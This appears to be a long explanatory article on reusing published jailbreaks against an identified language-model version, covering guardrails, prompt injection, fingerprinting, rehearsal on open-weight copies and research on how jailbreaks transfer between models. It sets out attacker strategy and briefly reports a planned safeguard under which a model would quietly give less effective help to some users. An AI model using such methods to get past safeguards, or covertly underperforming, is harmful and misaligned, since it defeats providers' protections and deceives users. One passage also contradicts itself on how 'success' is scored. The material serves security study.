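# Reusing Known Jailbreaks and Guardrail Weaknesses Against an Identified AI Model Version

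## Model versions, guardrails and known weaknesses

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models in chatbots, coding tools and customer-service pages, and build in safeguards so that the models refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a break-in. People keep finding ways around the refusals, and many publish their findings, usually naming the model they tested. An attacker who learns which model a service uses can therefore look up these findings instead of starting from nothing. How much this helps depends first on how specifically the model's name identifies what is running, and names are often less specific than one would expect.

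### One name, several models

A model version is one specific trained model with a fixed set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers often label a version with a date. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), a paper on identifying which model an application runs on, gives "gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09" as an example. "GPT-4" alone names a family of models, and "ChatGPT" names a product.

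Names that look like versions can also be reassigned to different models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company changed the model behind the name "chat-latest" in June, August, October and November 2026. Software that requests "gpt-5.6" gets gpt-5.6-sol, one of three models that OpenAI released under that number in July. OpenAI also sometimes updates a model without renaming it. OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, so jailbreak reports from early May and from June concern somewhat different systems with the same name.

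OpenAI also retires versions, and sorts its models into active, deprecated (still usable, with a retirement date) and shut down. Once a model is shut down, its interface no longer accepts requests, so nobody can attack the model that way. Which versions a shutdown covers can be unclear even to paying customers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who ran a product on gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 asked whether the shutdown set for December 10, 2026 covered only that dated release or everything sold as gpt-5-mini.

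Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. By the time of Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, sensitive biology requests went to Opus 5 instead. The requests jailbreakers care about most are therefore the ones most likely to reach a model other than the one named. Two model names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model, with different safeguards.

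### Trained refusals and added filters

"Guardrail" is the general word for any safeguard against harmful output, and it covers two quite different things.

Safety training changes the model itself. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it further on answers that people wrote as good examples and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes this second stage as a way to curb undesirable or harmful output. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's parameters, so every copy of the version has it, including copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. However, anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also train the refusals away.

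Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes filters that are separate from the model. They are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to also block a good deal of content that is probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets past such a filter may therefore have unlocked only content blocked as a precaution, and nothing of much use.

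Changing a model's safety training creates a new version, and every old jailbreak has to be retested on it. Changing a filter can also stop a published jailbreak from working, but the model version stays the same. This happened with Fable 5 in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It described this filter as the remedy and did not mention retraining the model. The figure doesn't cover reworded variants of the technique, and the new filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. Still, a record from early June that the technique worked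 on Fable 5 was mostly useless by July, even though the product name had not changed.

### The vocabulary of attacks

A theatre staging a murder mystery might put a chatbot on its website and instruct it never to reveal the killer.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards are meant to block. A visitor who gets the killer's name by asking for help with the costumes has jailbroken the chatbot. If the same trick also reveals the second-act twist and the leading man's salary, it is a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden requests. If the trick is a fixed wording with a gap for whichever secret the visitor wants, it is an attack template.

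"Universal" in this sense describes the range of requests a jailbreak works on, not the number of models. An attack found on one model "transfers" if it also works on another. The costume question transfers if it also works at the theatre across the street, whose chatbot runs on a different model. NIST makes the same distinction, and a jailbreak can easily have one property without the other.

Prompt injection needs a third party. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while it works for somebody else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter did nothing wrong and gets a bad shortlist. (Many writers also speak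 of "direct" prompt injection, where the user types the overriding instructions himself. Here the term means only the hidden kind.)

An attack is static if the attacker prepares it beforehand and sends it unchanged, regardless of the replies. For example, a visitor who pastes the same costume question into every theatre's chatbot is running a static attack. The attack becomes adaptive if the visitor reads a refusal, notices that the chatbot will discuss wigs, and asks about wigs next. A published jailbreak starts out static, but its user can adapt it at any point.

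The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. If the visitor asks a hundred times and gets the name thirty times, the rate is 30%. If twenty of the other replies hint that the butler is worth watching, a strict judge would still give 30%, but a lenient one would give 50%. Published rates are therefore hard to compare when they come from different judges.

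A chatbot's vulnerability profile records how often it fails to refuse each question in a fixed set, such as fifty questions about the plot, when each is asked many times. The profile is more useful than the average success rate to an attacker with a particular question, because two chatbots can both give way 10% of the time on average but on entirely different questions.

### Where the comparison with software holds, and where it fails

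The idea of looking up a version's weaknesses comes from conventional computer security, where a break-in, or an authorised test of one, usually starts with reconnaissance. Pasquini and colleagues explain that an attacker can send a few probes to a remote machine and identify its operating system from small peculiarities in its network replies. The attacker then looks up that system's known flaws and tries one that fits. Many flaws are on record because software security has institutions that collect them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point to CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has taken in reports and brokered fixes since 1988. They want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. So far, information about jailbreaks has to be pieced together from papers, company posts and social media.

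The larger difference lies in the flaws themselves. A software flaw is usually present or absent: a given release contains the faulty line of code or it doesn't. Exploits can misfire, but the fault is there to be found every time. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can meet a refusal at noon and an answer a minute later. What a published jailbreak offers on a given version is a probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

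1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 5%, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but at least one of twenty attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. A weakness that looks negligible in a table of single attempts can therefore be quite usable for someone who keeps trying. A provider that closes accounts after a few suspicious requests removes much of that advantage. The formula also assumes one value of *p*, but in practice *p* differs from request to request, and where it is zero, repeated attempts don't help.

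Patching a jailbreak also achieves less than patching ordinary software, and usually means only that a known wording now fails most of the time. In SQL injection, an old attack, somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it completely with a technique that stops the database from reading the visitor's text as a command. David C argues that prompt injection has no comparable fix, because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data and only predicts the next token (piece of text). He thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely. His argument applies fairly well to jailbreaks, since a trained refusal is also a tendency rather than a rule that the machine enforces.

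A model's replies depend on more than its version. Pasquini and colleagues also list its randomness settings, the application's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), and any components that fetch documents or make the model reason in steps. In earlier work on machine-learning flaws in general, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that exploits tend to be brittle and often fail, and that a weakness may exist only in one user's model because many systems adapt to their users. That last point applies less to today's big chatbots, where one trained model serves a great many people and a working jailbreak therefore has a large market.

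### Three uses of a known version

The simplest approach is to resend a published prompt that worked on this version. This takes almost no skill, but a new filter can block it more easily than other approaches.

An attacker can also use reports on a version to choose a type of attack. If they show that role-play works more often than requests in a rare language, for example, he can write his own role-play prompt. This takes more work, but the prompt should survive small changes better because his exact wording won't be in any filter. The draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 has one score for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and another for the effort needed to turn it into a working attack. A technique that is already public receives the maximum on the first score. Knowing the version helps mainly with obtaining a technique, by showing which one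 to look for.

Rehearsal, by contrast, needs no published weakness. If the version is open-weight, the attacker can download it and practise in private, with full access to its parameters. If the model is closed, the attacker can practise on the vendor's own interface and approach the real target only with an attack that works. Pasquini and colleagues note that this lowers the risk of the target's operator noticing the attacker. They add that vendors typically don't limit the number of prompts, but that looks dated, since OpenAI now refers its customers to rate limits for each model. A rehearsal copy also lacks the target's system prompt and filters, so the attacker practises under partly different conditions.

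Security practitioners disagree about how much knowing the model version helps an attacker. In *LLMmap puts its finger on ML attacks* (Mello, 2026), David Lindner of Contrast Security says that attackers who know the version can draw on existing research into its weaknesses and guardrails. Noah Stone of GrayNoise agrees that knowing the version replaces guesswork in choosing a jailbreak, but adds that prompt injection has worked in many documented cases where the attacker did not know which model was running. Both are giving professional opinions, without measurements.

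### Announced, inferred and unknown versions

All three uses depend on the attacker having identified the version correctly. This is easy when the version is announced, as when a customer selects a dated release by name or a company states which model its product runs on. But announcements can be incomplete. Anthropic tells users when Fable 5 blocks a request and passes it to another model, but not all of its safeguards were originally visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was originally going to give less effective help with building advanced language models without notifying the user, and that an outcry led Anthropic to make this safeguard visible.

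If the provider doesn't disclose the model version, an attacker may infer it from how the service behaves, which is called fingerprinting. Asking the model is unreliable, as Pasquini and colleagues found when Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4. Because any inference can be wrong, the attacker should expect a success rate of *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the probability that the guess is right, *a* is the chosen attack's success rate on the version it was meant for, and *b* is its success rate on whatever else may be running. If *b* is close to *a*, identifying the version correctly improves the attacker's chances very little.

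An attacker who doesn't know the model version can only try techniques that work on language models in general, but there may be many of these. NIST observes that techniques for bypassing safeguards often work on different kinds of models. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested in some way, though protection varied between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The techniques weren't tailored to a particular model, but the results still depended heavily on which model was tested.

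An attacker who knows the version should be compared with a competent attacker who doesn't. Suppose there are ten published techniques, and only one works on the target, but it works every time. Trying them in random order takes five and a half attempts on average, while an attacker who has looked up the right one needs a single attempt. This saves only a few minutes of typing if attempts are free and nobody is watching, but if the second refusal closes the account, the attacker trying techniques at random will usually lose the account before finding the one that works. Real techniques succeed only some of the time, and several may work on the same model, so experiments have to measure how much knowing the exact version helps, compared with knowing only that the target is a language model.

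## Training experiments: why two versions fail on different prompts

Knowing the exact version helps an attacker only if different versions fail on different prompts. By 2023, researchers had an explanation of why language models can be jailbroken, but no one ran a large experiment on how much the failures differ between almost identical models until 2026.

### The 2023 explanation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two faults in the way developers train models.

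They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, if an attacker gets the model to begin its reply eagerly, a refusal is very unlikely to come next, so the model tends to continue. The wording matters a good deal. When the researchers replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

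The other fault, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns language from a very wide range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. So it may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two ideas and tried them on the leading models of early 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks worked on over 96% of the harmful requests, and on all 32 that the team had adapted from the companies' own safety tests. Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks may be inherent in this way of training, and that making models larger wouldn't be enough to get rid of them.

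Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses mismatched generalisation to explain why attacks that a model resists one at a time might succeed in combination. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the 2023 account a prominent hypothesis, but adds that specifically why safeguards fail under certain attacks remains poorly understood.

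The 2023 account predicts that every version trained in the usual way will have jailbreaks, because each has both faults. It doesn't predict which jailbreaks will work on which version, and this is a serious gap for an attacker targeting a particular one. For example, if two models learned the same encoding from the internet and neither saw it in safety training, the account predicts that they will both be vulnerable to encoded requests. If one of them refuses those requests anyway, the account can't explain why, except perhaps that its refusals happened to generalise a bit further.

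Settling this requires a set of models that differ in one known respect. Commercial releases differ in data, size, design and safety training all at once, so comparing them doesn't settle it either.

### One hundred and fifty nearly identical models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, assembled such a set. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of small, one-billion-parameter models. It has three models for each of 25 "data recipes", which are bodies of text that differ in their sources and filtering. The three models for a recipe differ only in their pretraining seed, the number that sets a model's initial random parameters and the order of its training text. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens.

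These 75 base models could only continue text. The team put each one through the same public course of safety training in two separate runs, changing only the post-training seed, which controlled the order of the training examples. This produced 150 models (25 recipes × 3 base models × 2 runs). Each is strictly a separate model version, although most people would call the six from one recipe the same model because they have the same design, data and safety training.

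Every model then responded to 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, for about 9.6 million responses in all. The prompts came from public collections, and each wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak. The team removed prompts that overlapped too much with the safety training, since a model might have memorized refusals to them. A classifier called WildGuard labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's vulnerability profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on the 3,212 prompts.

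### Separating real differences from luck

Twenty responses are a small sample. A model that fails to refuse a prompt half the time will average ten failures in 20 tries, but eight or twelve would be common. The same model could therefore score 40% in one test and 60% in the next, so two measured profiles will differ somewhat even if the models are identical.

Chang and colleagues compared profiles by their correlation, *r*. It is 1 if the two models' rates rise and fall exactly in step from prompt to prompt, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Luck in the sampling pulls *r* towards 0. To undo this, the team used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

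corrected *r* = *r* / √(*ρ*<sub>a</sub> *ρ*<sub>b</sub>).

Here *ρ* is a model's reliability, meaning how well its profile would correlate with a second measurement of the same model. The team estimated it by splitting the 20 responses into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and calculating the correlation *h* between them. Because each half has only ten responses, they used *ρ* = 2*h* / (1 + *h*) to estimate the reliability of all 20.

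Suppose the halves correlate at 0.896 in each of two models. Both profiles then have a reliability of 1.792 / 1.896, or about 0.945. If the two profiles correlate at 0.930, the corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945 = 0.984, so most of the apparent disagreement was due to chance. If they correlate at 0.767, the corrected correlation is only about 0.81, and a real difference remains. Across twelve models trained with the team's main recipe, 0.930 is the average observed correlation for pairs from the same pretraining run, and 0.767 is the average for pairs from different runs.

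A correlation between two models' failure profiles doesn't measure how often either model fails overall. If one model failed ten percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their profiles would still correlate perfectly.

### The training run matters more than the text

Across all 25 recipes, two models from the same pretraining run, which Chang and colleagues call twins, correlated at 0.984 on average. The average was 0.811 for models trained on the same data with different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 when the data differed too. Changing the seed lowered the correlation about five times as much as changing the data. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in every recipe. All twins correlated at 0.966 or higher, while pairs from different runs reached at most 0.863.

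This result is surprising at first, because one would expect what a model reads to matter more than the order in which it reads it. The data does seem to affect how often a model fails. The team attributed 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the shuffling of the safety training. But the interval around the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and with a second classifier as judge, the pretraining run's share was larger than the recipe's. The finding about how many prompts work is therefore much less certain than the finding about which ones do.

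Some prompts work on nearly every model and others on almost none, which partly explains why the correlation is as high as 0.811 even though the models supposedly break on different jailbreaks. Among twelve models trained with the main recipe, 4.7% of the prompts broke every model at least nine times in ten, and 6.7% broke none of them more than one time in ten. An attacker using these prompts would gain little from knowing which of the twelve models he faced. That knowledge could matter for the other 89% or so, though some of those may work about half the time on all twelve.

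The team could remove much of this shared agreement for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was in general and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both estimates. The remainder shows whether a particular template works unusually well with a particular request. On this remainder, twins still correlated at 0.946, but separate runs on the same data correlated at only 0.421. This suggests that much of what is peculiar to a version lies in how it responds to specific pairings of template and request, which a ranking of templates would miss.

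The judge, WildGuard, is a weak point because it mistook many refusals for compliance. By its labels, the 150 models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time, but a manual audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Since twins write very similar responses, WildGuard could also misjudge both in the same way, which would make them look more alike than they are. To check, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each response or how WildGuard had labelled it. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for twins than for separate runs, with a wide interval of 0.036 to 0.294. By WildGuard's labels on the same responses, it was 0.203 higher. Neither figure is corrected for luck. When the two authors disagreed, they settled on the label of the one who had registered the study's prediction about twice as often as the other's. This is a weakness, although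 each author's own labels also showed a difference. The direction of the result looks reliable, but its size is less certain.

The pattern doesn't seem to depend on one set of safety data. When the team replaced the safety examples with others from different public sources, the gap between twins and separate runs on the main recipe went from 0.175 to 0.178.

### Running the same seed again

Repeating the old seed did not bring the old profile back when Chang and colleagues tried it twice with one of the DataDecide models. Both reruns began from exactly the same parameters as the original and used the same text in the same order. After safety training, models from the three runs had an average cross-run correlation of 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds on this recipe and far below the 0.985 for twins.

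The likely cause is rounding. Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary, and each order rounds slightly differently. In short test runs with the same seed, the parameters differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. By the end of a full run, the distance between the first rerun's parameters and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a model trained with another seed. The team also trained models that shared only the starting parameters or only the order of the text with an earlier run. Sharing either one produced no detectable gain in agreement.

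Safety training was far more repeatable. When the team reran it on twelve models with the same seeds and a slightly different division of work between processors, the old and new profiles correlated at 0.9999 after correction.

An attacker therefore couldn't reconstruct a target's weaknesses from a leaked training recipe, even with its seed, and would need the trained parameters or a good number of the model's responses.

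Part of the difference between runs can be located inside the models. On each prompt, the team replaced one internal number associated with refusing with the value from a model of another run. This raised the correlation between the two models' profiles about halfway to the level of twins. The test covered twelve pairings on a single recipe, so it is a partial explanation at best, but it explains more than the 2023 account about why a prompt works on one version and not on another.

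### The best template changes, but strong prompts stay strong

An attacker may only want to know which published template works best on his target, rather than its whole profile. Chang and colleagues checked whether the most successful of the 91 templates on one model was also the most successful on another. It was in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Chance would give about 1%, so even a ranking from a different pretraining run is informative, though its top template is usually not the best one for the target.

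The other measures of how well an attack carries over look more favourable to the attacker:

| What carries over to a second model | Same pretraining run | New run, same data | New run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that break the first model at least 9 times in 10 and do the same to the second | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success rate of the first model's strongest tenth of prompts, relative to their rate on the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
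| Leads of 10 to 20 points between two templates that are reversed on the second model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

The best template on one version usually loses first place on another, yet the strongest prompts remain 93% as effective. Both can happen because small changes in success rates can change which template ranks first. For example, if three templates succeed 94%, 93% and 92% of the time on one version and 90%, 92% and 91% on the next, the second becomes the best, but an attacker still using the first would gain only two percentage points by switching. Some of the real changes were larger, since even a lead of 10 to 20 points was reversed about a quarter of the time. The ranking is also less steady because each template's score rests on only 5 to 24 prompts, whereas the 93% is an average over 322 prompts, many of which are strong on almost any of these models.

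In the top row of the table, even twins agree on only 75% of the highly reliable prompts, because a prompt that succeeds 18 times out of 20 on one model and 17 times on the other counts as highly reliable only on the first. Real reversals, where a prompt works at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other, are rare. They make up about 0.2% of prompts between separate runs on the same data, or roughly seven in the whole set, and there was only one between twins in more than 240,000 comparisons.

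The right comparison for the 93% is a list of jailbreak prompts picked at random, which would score around 53% or a little higher, since that is how often these models failed to refuse according to WildGuard. Somebody who has tested only a similar model can therefore get most of the value of a good list, and knowing the exact run adds the last seven percent. That helps little if an attacker has unlimited tries and would accept an answer to any of many requests. It probably helps more if he needs a specific request answered before the provider closes his account, because separate runs differ most in which combinations of template and request succeed. The 93% may also be somewhat too high, since a prompt whose refusals WildGuard regularly misclassifies will look strong on every model.

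### What one copy reveals about another

The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one profile that a linear prediction from the other accounts for. It is about 97% for twins and about 66% for separate runs on the same data. Someone who has measured one model can therefore predict its twin's refusals on individual prompts very well, even though the twin went through its safety training in a different order. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and a company runs the same file with the same settings, the attacker's results will differ from the company's only because of random sampling.

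The same property lets the profile identify which pretraining run a model came from, because twins resemble each other more closely than any two models from different runs do. For each of the 75 pretraining runs, Chang and colleagues took one model as a reference and treated its twin as an unknown. They then matched each unknown to the reference with the most similar profile, and got all 75 right. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still got 98% right on average. Identifying the data recipe of a run they hadn't seen before was much harder. They got 24 of 50 right, while random guessing would get about 2.

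An attacker who tries out jailbreaks on an unknown service therefore also collects evidence about which model it runs. If he already has a reference profile of that model and recognises it from 50 prompts, he can look up its likely responses to the other three thousand. But the experiment used 20 responses per prompt, so 50 prompts would mean a thousand jailbreak attempts, which a provider that monitors its traffic might well notice. The team also tested the matching only on models with reshuffled safety training, and a company that retrains a model on its own data changes much more than that.

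### From a new seed to a vendor's update

The models in this experiment are tiny by current standards. The team also tested models of 150 million and 300 million parameters and found a gap between twins and separate runs there too. When the judge counted non-refusals, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. When it counted harmful responses instead, the gap was 0.064 at 150 million and 0.165 at a billion. These trends seem to run in opposite directions, and neither is a good basis for guessing what happens in a model hundreds of times larger. Testing that directly would take a lot of computing, since the method needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Another group's runs at seven billion parameters took about 15,000 processor-hours each.

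Most of the results also measure refusal rather than harm, so a model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense counts as jailbroken. The three correlations keep the same order under WildGuard's separate label for harmful responses (0.986, 0.836 and 0.803), but that label doesn't show whether a response would be of practical use. The models had no added filters. Two services with the same filter in front of different models would block many of the same prompts, and might fail more alike than the models do without filters.

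The most important limit is that a vendor's update changes more than the random seed. The vendor can keep the base model and change the safety training, which probably alters the profile more than reshuffling the same examples does. Or it can release a new base model with a different size, design and data. One comparison in the study is closer to this second case. OLMo 2 1B, from Ai2, the research institute behind DataDecide, has the same size and nearly the same post-training recipe as the 150 models but a much longer pretraining. The 150 models' profiles had an average correlation of only 0.636 with its profile. For two commercial releases that differ in more ways, 0.811 may well be too high.

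Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked at a case between these extremes, where models share most of one pretraining run and differ only at its end. They took OLMo 2 1B at an early stage, after 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies on different data for another 500 million tokens each, about 1% of the training so far. For example, one copy got ordinary web text, one got mathematics, and one got safety text made up of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then went through identical training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, after which they refused about equally often.

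Every branch then went through the same helpfulness training, based on an AI model's judgements of which answers were better. All of them refused less afterwards. The web-text branch's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text branch's by 24.0. In a separate test, the researchers instead trained these two branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web-text branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text branch's by 6.1. Most of the safety text's protective effect disappeared when ordinary web text came after it in training.

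An update meant to improve helpfulness or arithmetic can weaken refusals as a side effect, and two models with the same refusal score before an update can have different scores after it. Published test results for one version are therefore a poor guide to the next, even if the vendor didn't change the safety examples. Lu and colleagues compared average refusal rates on plain harmful requests, so their study doesn't show whether the branches became vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests, so the refusal behavior it kept was partly a general reluctance to answer.

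The effect also shrank as the model's earlier training grew longer. The safety-text branch had an advantage of 9.1 points when the branches split at 49 billion tokens (measured on a slightly different set of prompts from the figures above). The advantage was about 3 points at 504 billion, though repeated runs varied by more than that, and about half a point at 4 trillion. Half a billion tokens is a tiny fraction of 4 trillion, and smaller doses at the early stage weakened the effect in the same way, so the share of training seems to matter more than the absolute amount. A vendor that makes only a very small change at the end of a long pretraining run may see little of this effect.

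## Transfer experiments: when a weakness found in one model works on another

An attacker often has a jailbreak that worked on one model and wants to use it on another, which may be closely related, distantly related or unrelated. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the strongest prompts kept about 93% of their effect on a model from a new training run, but the models were tiny and shared their design and safety training. Other researchers have tested models that differ in the ways real products do.

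### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers find prompts that jailbreak a source model, send them unchanged to a target model, and count how many work on it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes the threat behind these tests, which is that an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then use the same text on a larger, proprietary one.

The transfer rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a team writes 100 prompts, 40 of them jailbreak the source model, and 20 of those 40 also jailbreak the target. Some papers would report a transfer rate of 20%, because 20 of the 100 prompts worked on both models. Others would report 50%, because half of the prompts that worked on the source also worked on the target. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who already has a jailbreak that works on the source.

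An attack's success rate on a target model means little without knowing how often the target fails with no attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that uses an image prepared on a small open model. GPT-5 failed on 24% of the harmful test requests with no attack and on 26% with the image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 30% without the image and 20% with it. The attack barely transferred, although the 26% and 20% alone would suggest that it had transferred moderately well.

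### The 2023 claim and its critics

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG is an automated search that uses a model's parameters to find a string of text, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Strings found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on commercial models. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, put the success rates at over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. This did not hold in general; if it had, attackers would have needed to know almost nothing about their target.

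Transfer didn't hold in general. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested adversarial trigger strings on 13 open models. They reproduced the GPT-3.5 result but found little transfer to GPT-4 and inconsistent transfer among the open models. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, for example, strings from the 2023 source models did not increase jailbreak success on average. Strings found on Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although the two models differ mainly in size.

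The search often failed even on the model it was run on. Strings made for Llama 2 13B raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, so there was very little effect to carry over to the other Llama. The poor transfer is therefore better evidence that the attack was weak than that the two models differ, and only weak evidence that knowing just the model's family would hinder an attacker.

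Meade and colleagues' results show a clearer link between resistance and the type of safety training. The models that resisted best, Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, had all learned from judgements of which of two answers was better. Other developers had only trained their models to copy good example answers. Those models looked fairly safe, giving harmful answers to between 0.2% and 20% of plain harmful requests, but the strings jailbroke them much more easily. For this kind of attack, knowing how a developer taught a model to refuse may be more useful than knowing its model family.

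### Jailbreak strength

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why some jailbreaks transfer from one model to another and others don't. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to get 10,329 prompts, then ran each prompt ten times on every model, for a total of about two million responses.

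GPT-4o-mini judged each response using a standard set of instructions called StrongREJECT, scoring it from 0 to 1 for how harmful and how helpful it was. This is a stricter test than counting non-refusals. Angell and colleagues warn that weaker judges considerably overestimate transfer.

They then summarised the ten scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>10</sub>, in two ways:

strength = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>10</sub>) / 10

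success = the highest of *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>10</sub>

If two of a prompt's ten responses score 0.9 and the other eight are refusals that score 0, the prompt's strength is the average, 0.18, which measures how reliably the jailbreak works. Its success is the score of the worst response, 0.9.

The distinction matters because a model's responses to the same prompt vary so much. For nearly one in five prompts, the same model's ten scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. A researcher who tried such a prompt only once could easily record it as harmless.

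The team measured each prompt's strength on the source model and its success on the target, where it counted as working if its best score in ten attempts reached 0.5. This standard is generous, since even a fairly unreliable prompt will often work at least once. It suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes transfer look easier than it is for someone who gets one attempt.

### Model similarity

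The same team measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, and prompts that it treats as alike end up with lists that lie close together. Angell and colleagues put 10,000 harmless prompts through every model and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours among the others. The similarity of two models is

neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

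For example, two models can be compared on four prompts, about bread, cake, tax and mortgages, using the single nearest neighbour of each. In the first model, bread and cake are nearest to each other, and so are tax and mortgages. The second model is the same except that mortgages are nearest to cake. The models share three links (bread to cake, cake to bread, and tax to mortgages) out of five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

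The score falls quickly as models disagree. Two models that share two thirds of their neighbours score only 0.5, and few pairs in the study scored higher. Because the prompts are harmless, the score shouldn't simply reflect which requests the models refuse.

For each pair of models, the team then checked how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They measured this as the probability that a random prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. They averaged the results for both directions, since either model could be the source.

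Highly similar models never showed weak transfer by this measure. Transfer between dissimilar models varied and was sometimes strong. Similarity therefore seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary, so an attacker can't assume a jailbreak will fail just because the target is unlike the model he found it on.

The measure reflects how well the source ranks the prompts, not how many of them work. A target could fail on only three of the 10,329 prompts and still get a perfect 1, if those three were the strongest on the source. An attacker can still use the ranking to decide what to try first, but a high score doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

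The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The study's total of 380 pairs includes each pair twice, once in each direction. Extending this trend to today's much larger commercial models would be risky.

Similar models also tend to come from the same family. Two Llama models may have similar representations and share jailbreaks because their data and safety training were similar, without the representations causing the jailbreaks to transfer. However, the team found in three pairs of models from different families that training one model to imitate the other's harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer better. This is fairly good evidence that similarity itself contributes, though three pairs is a small sample.

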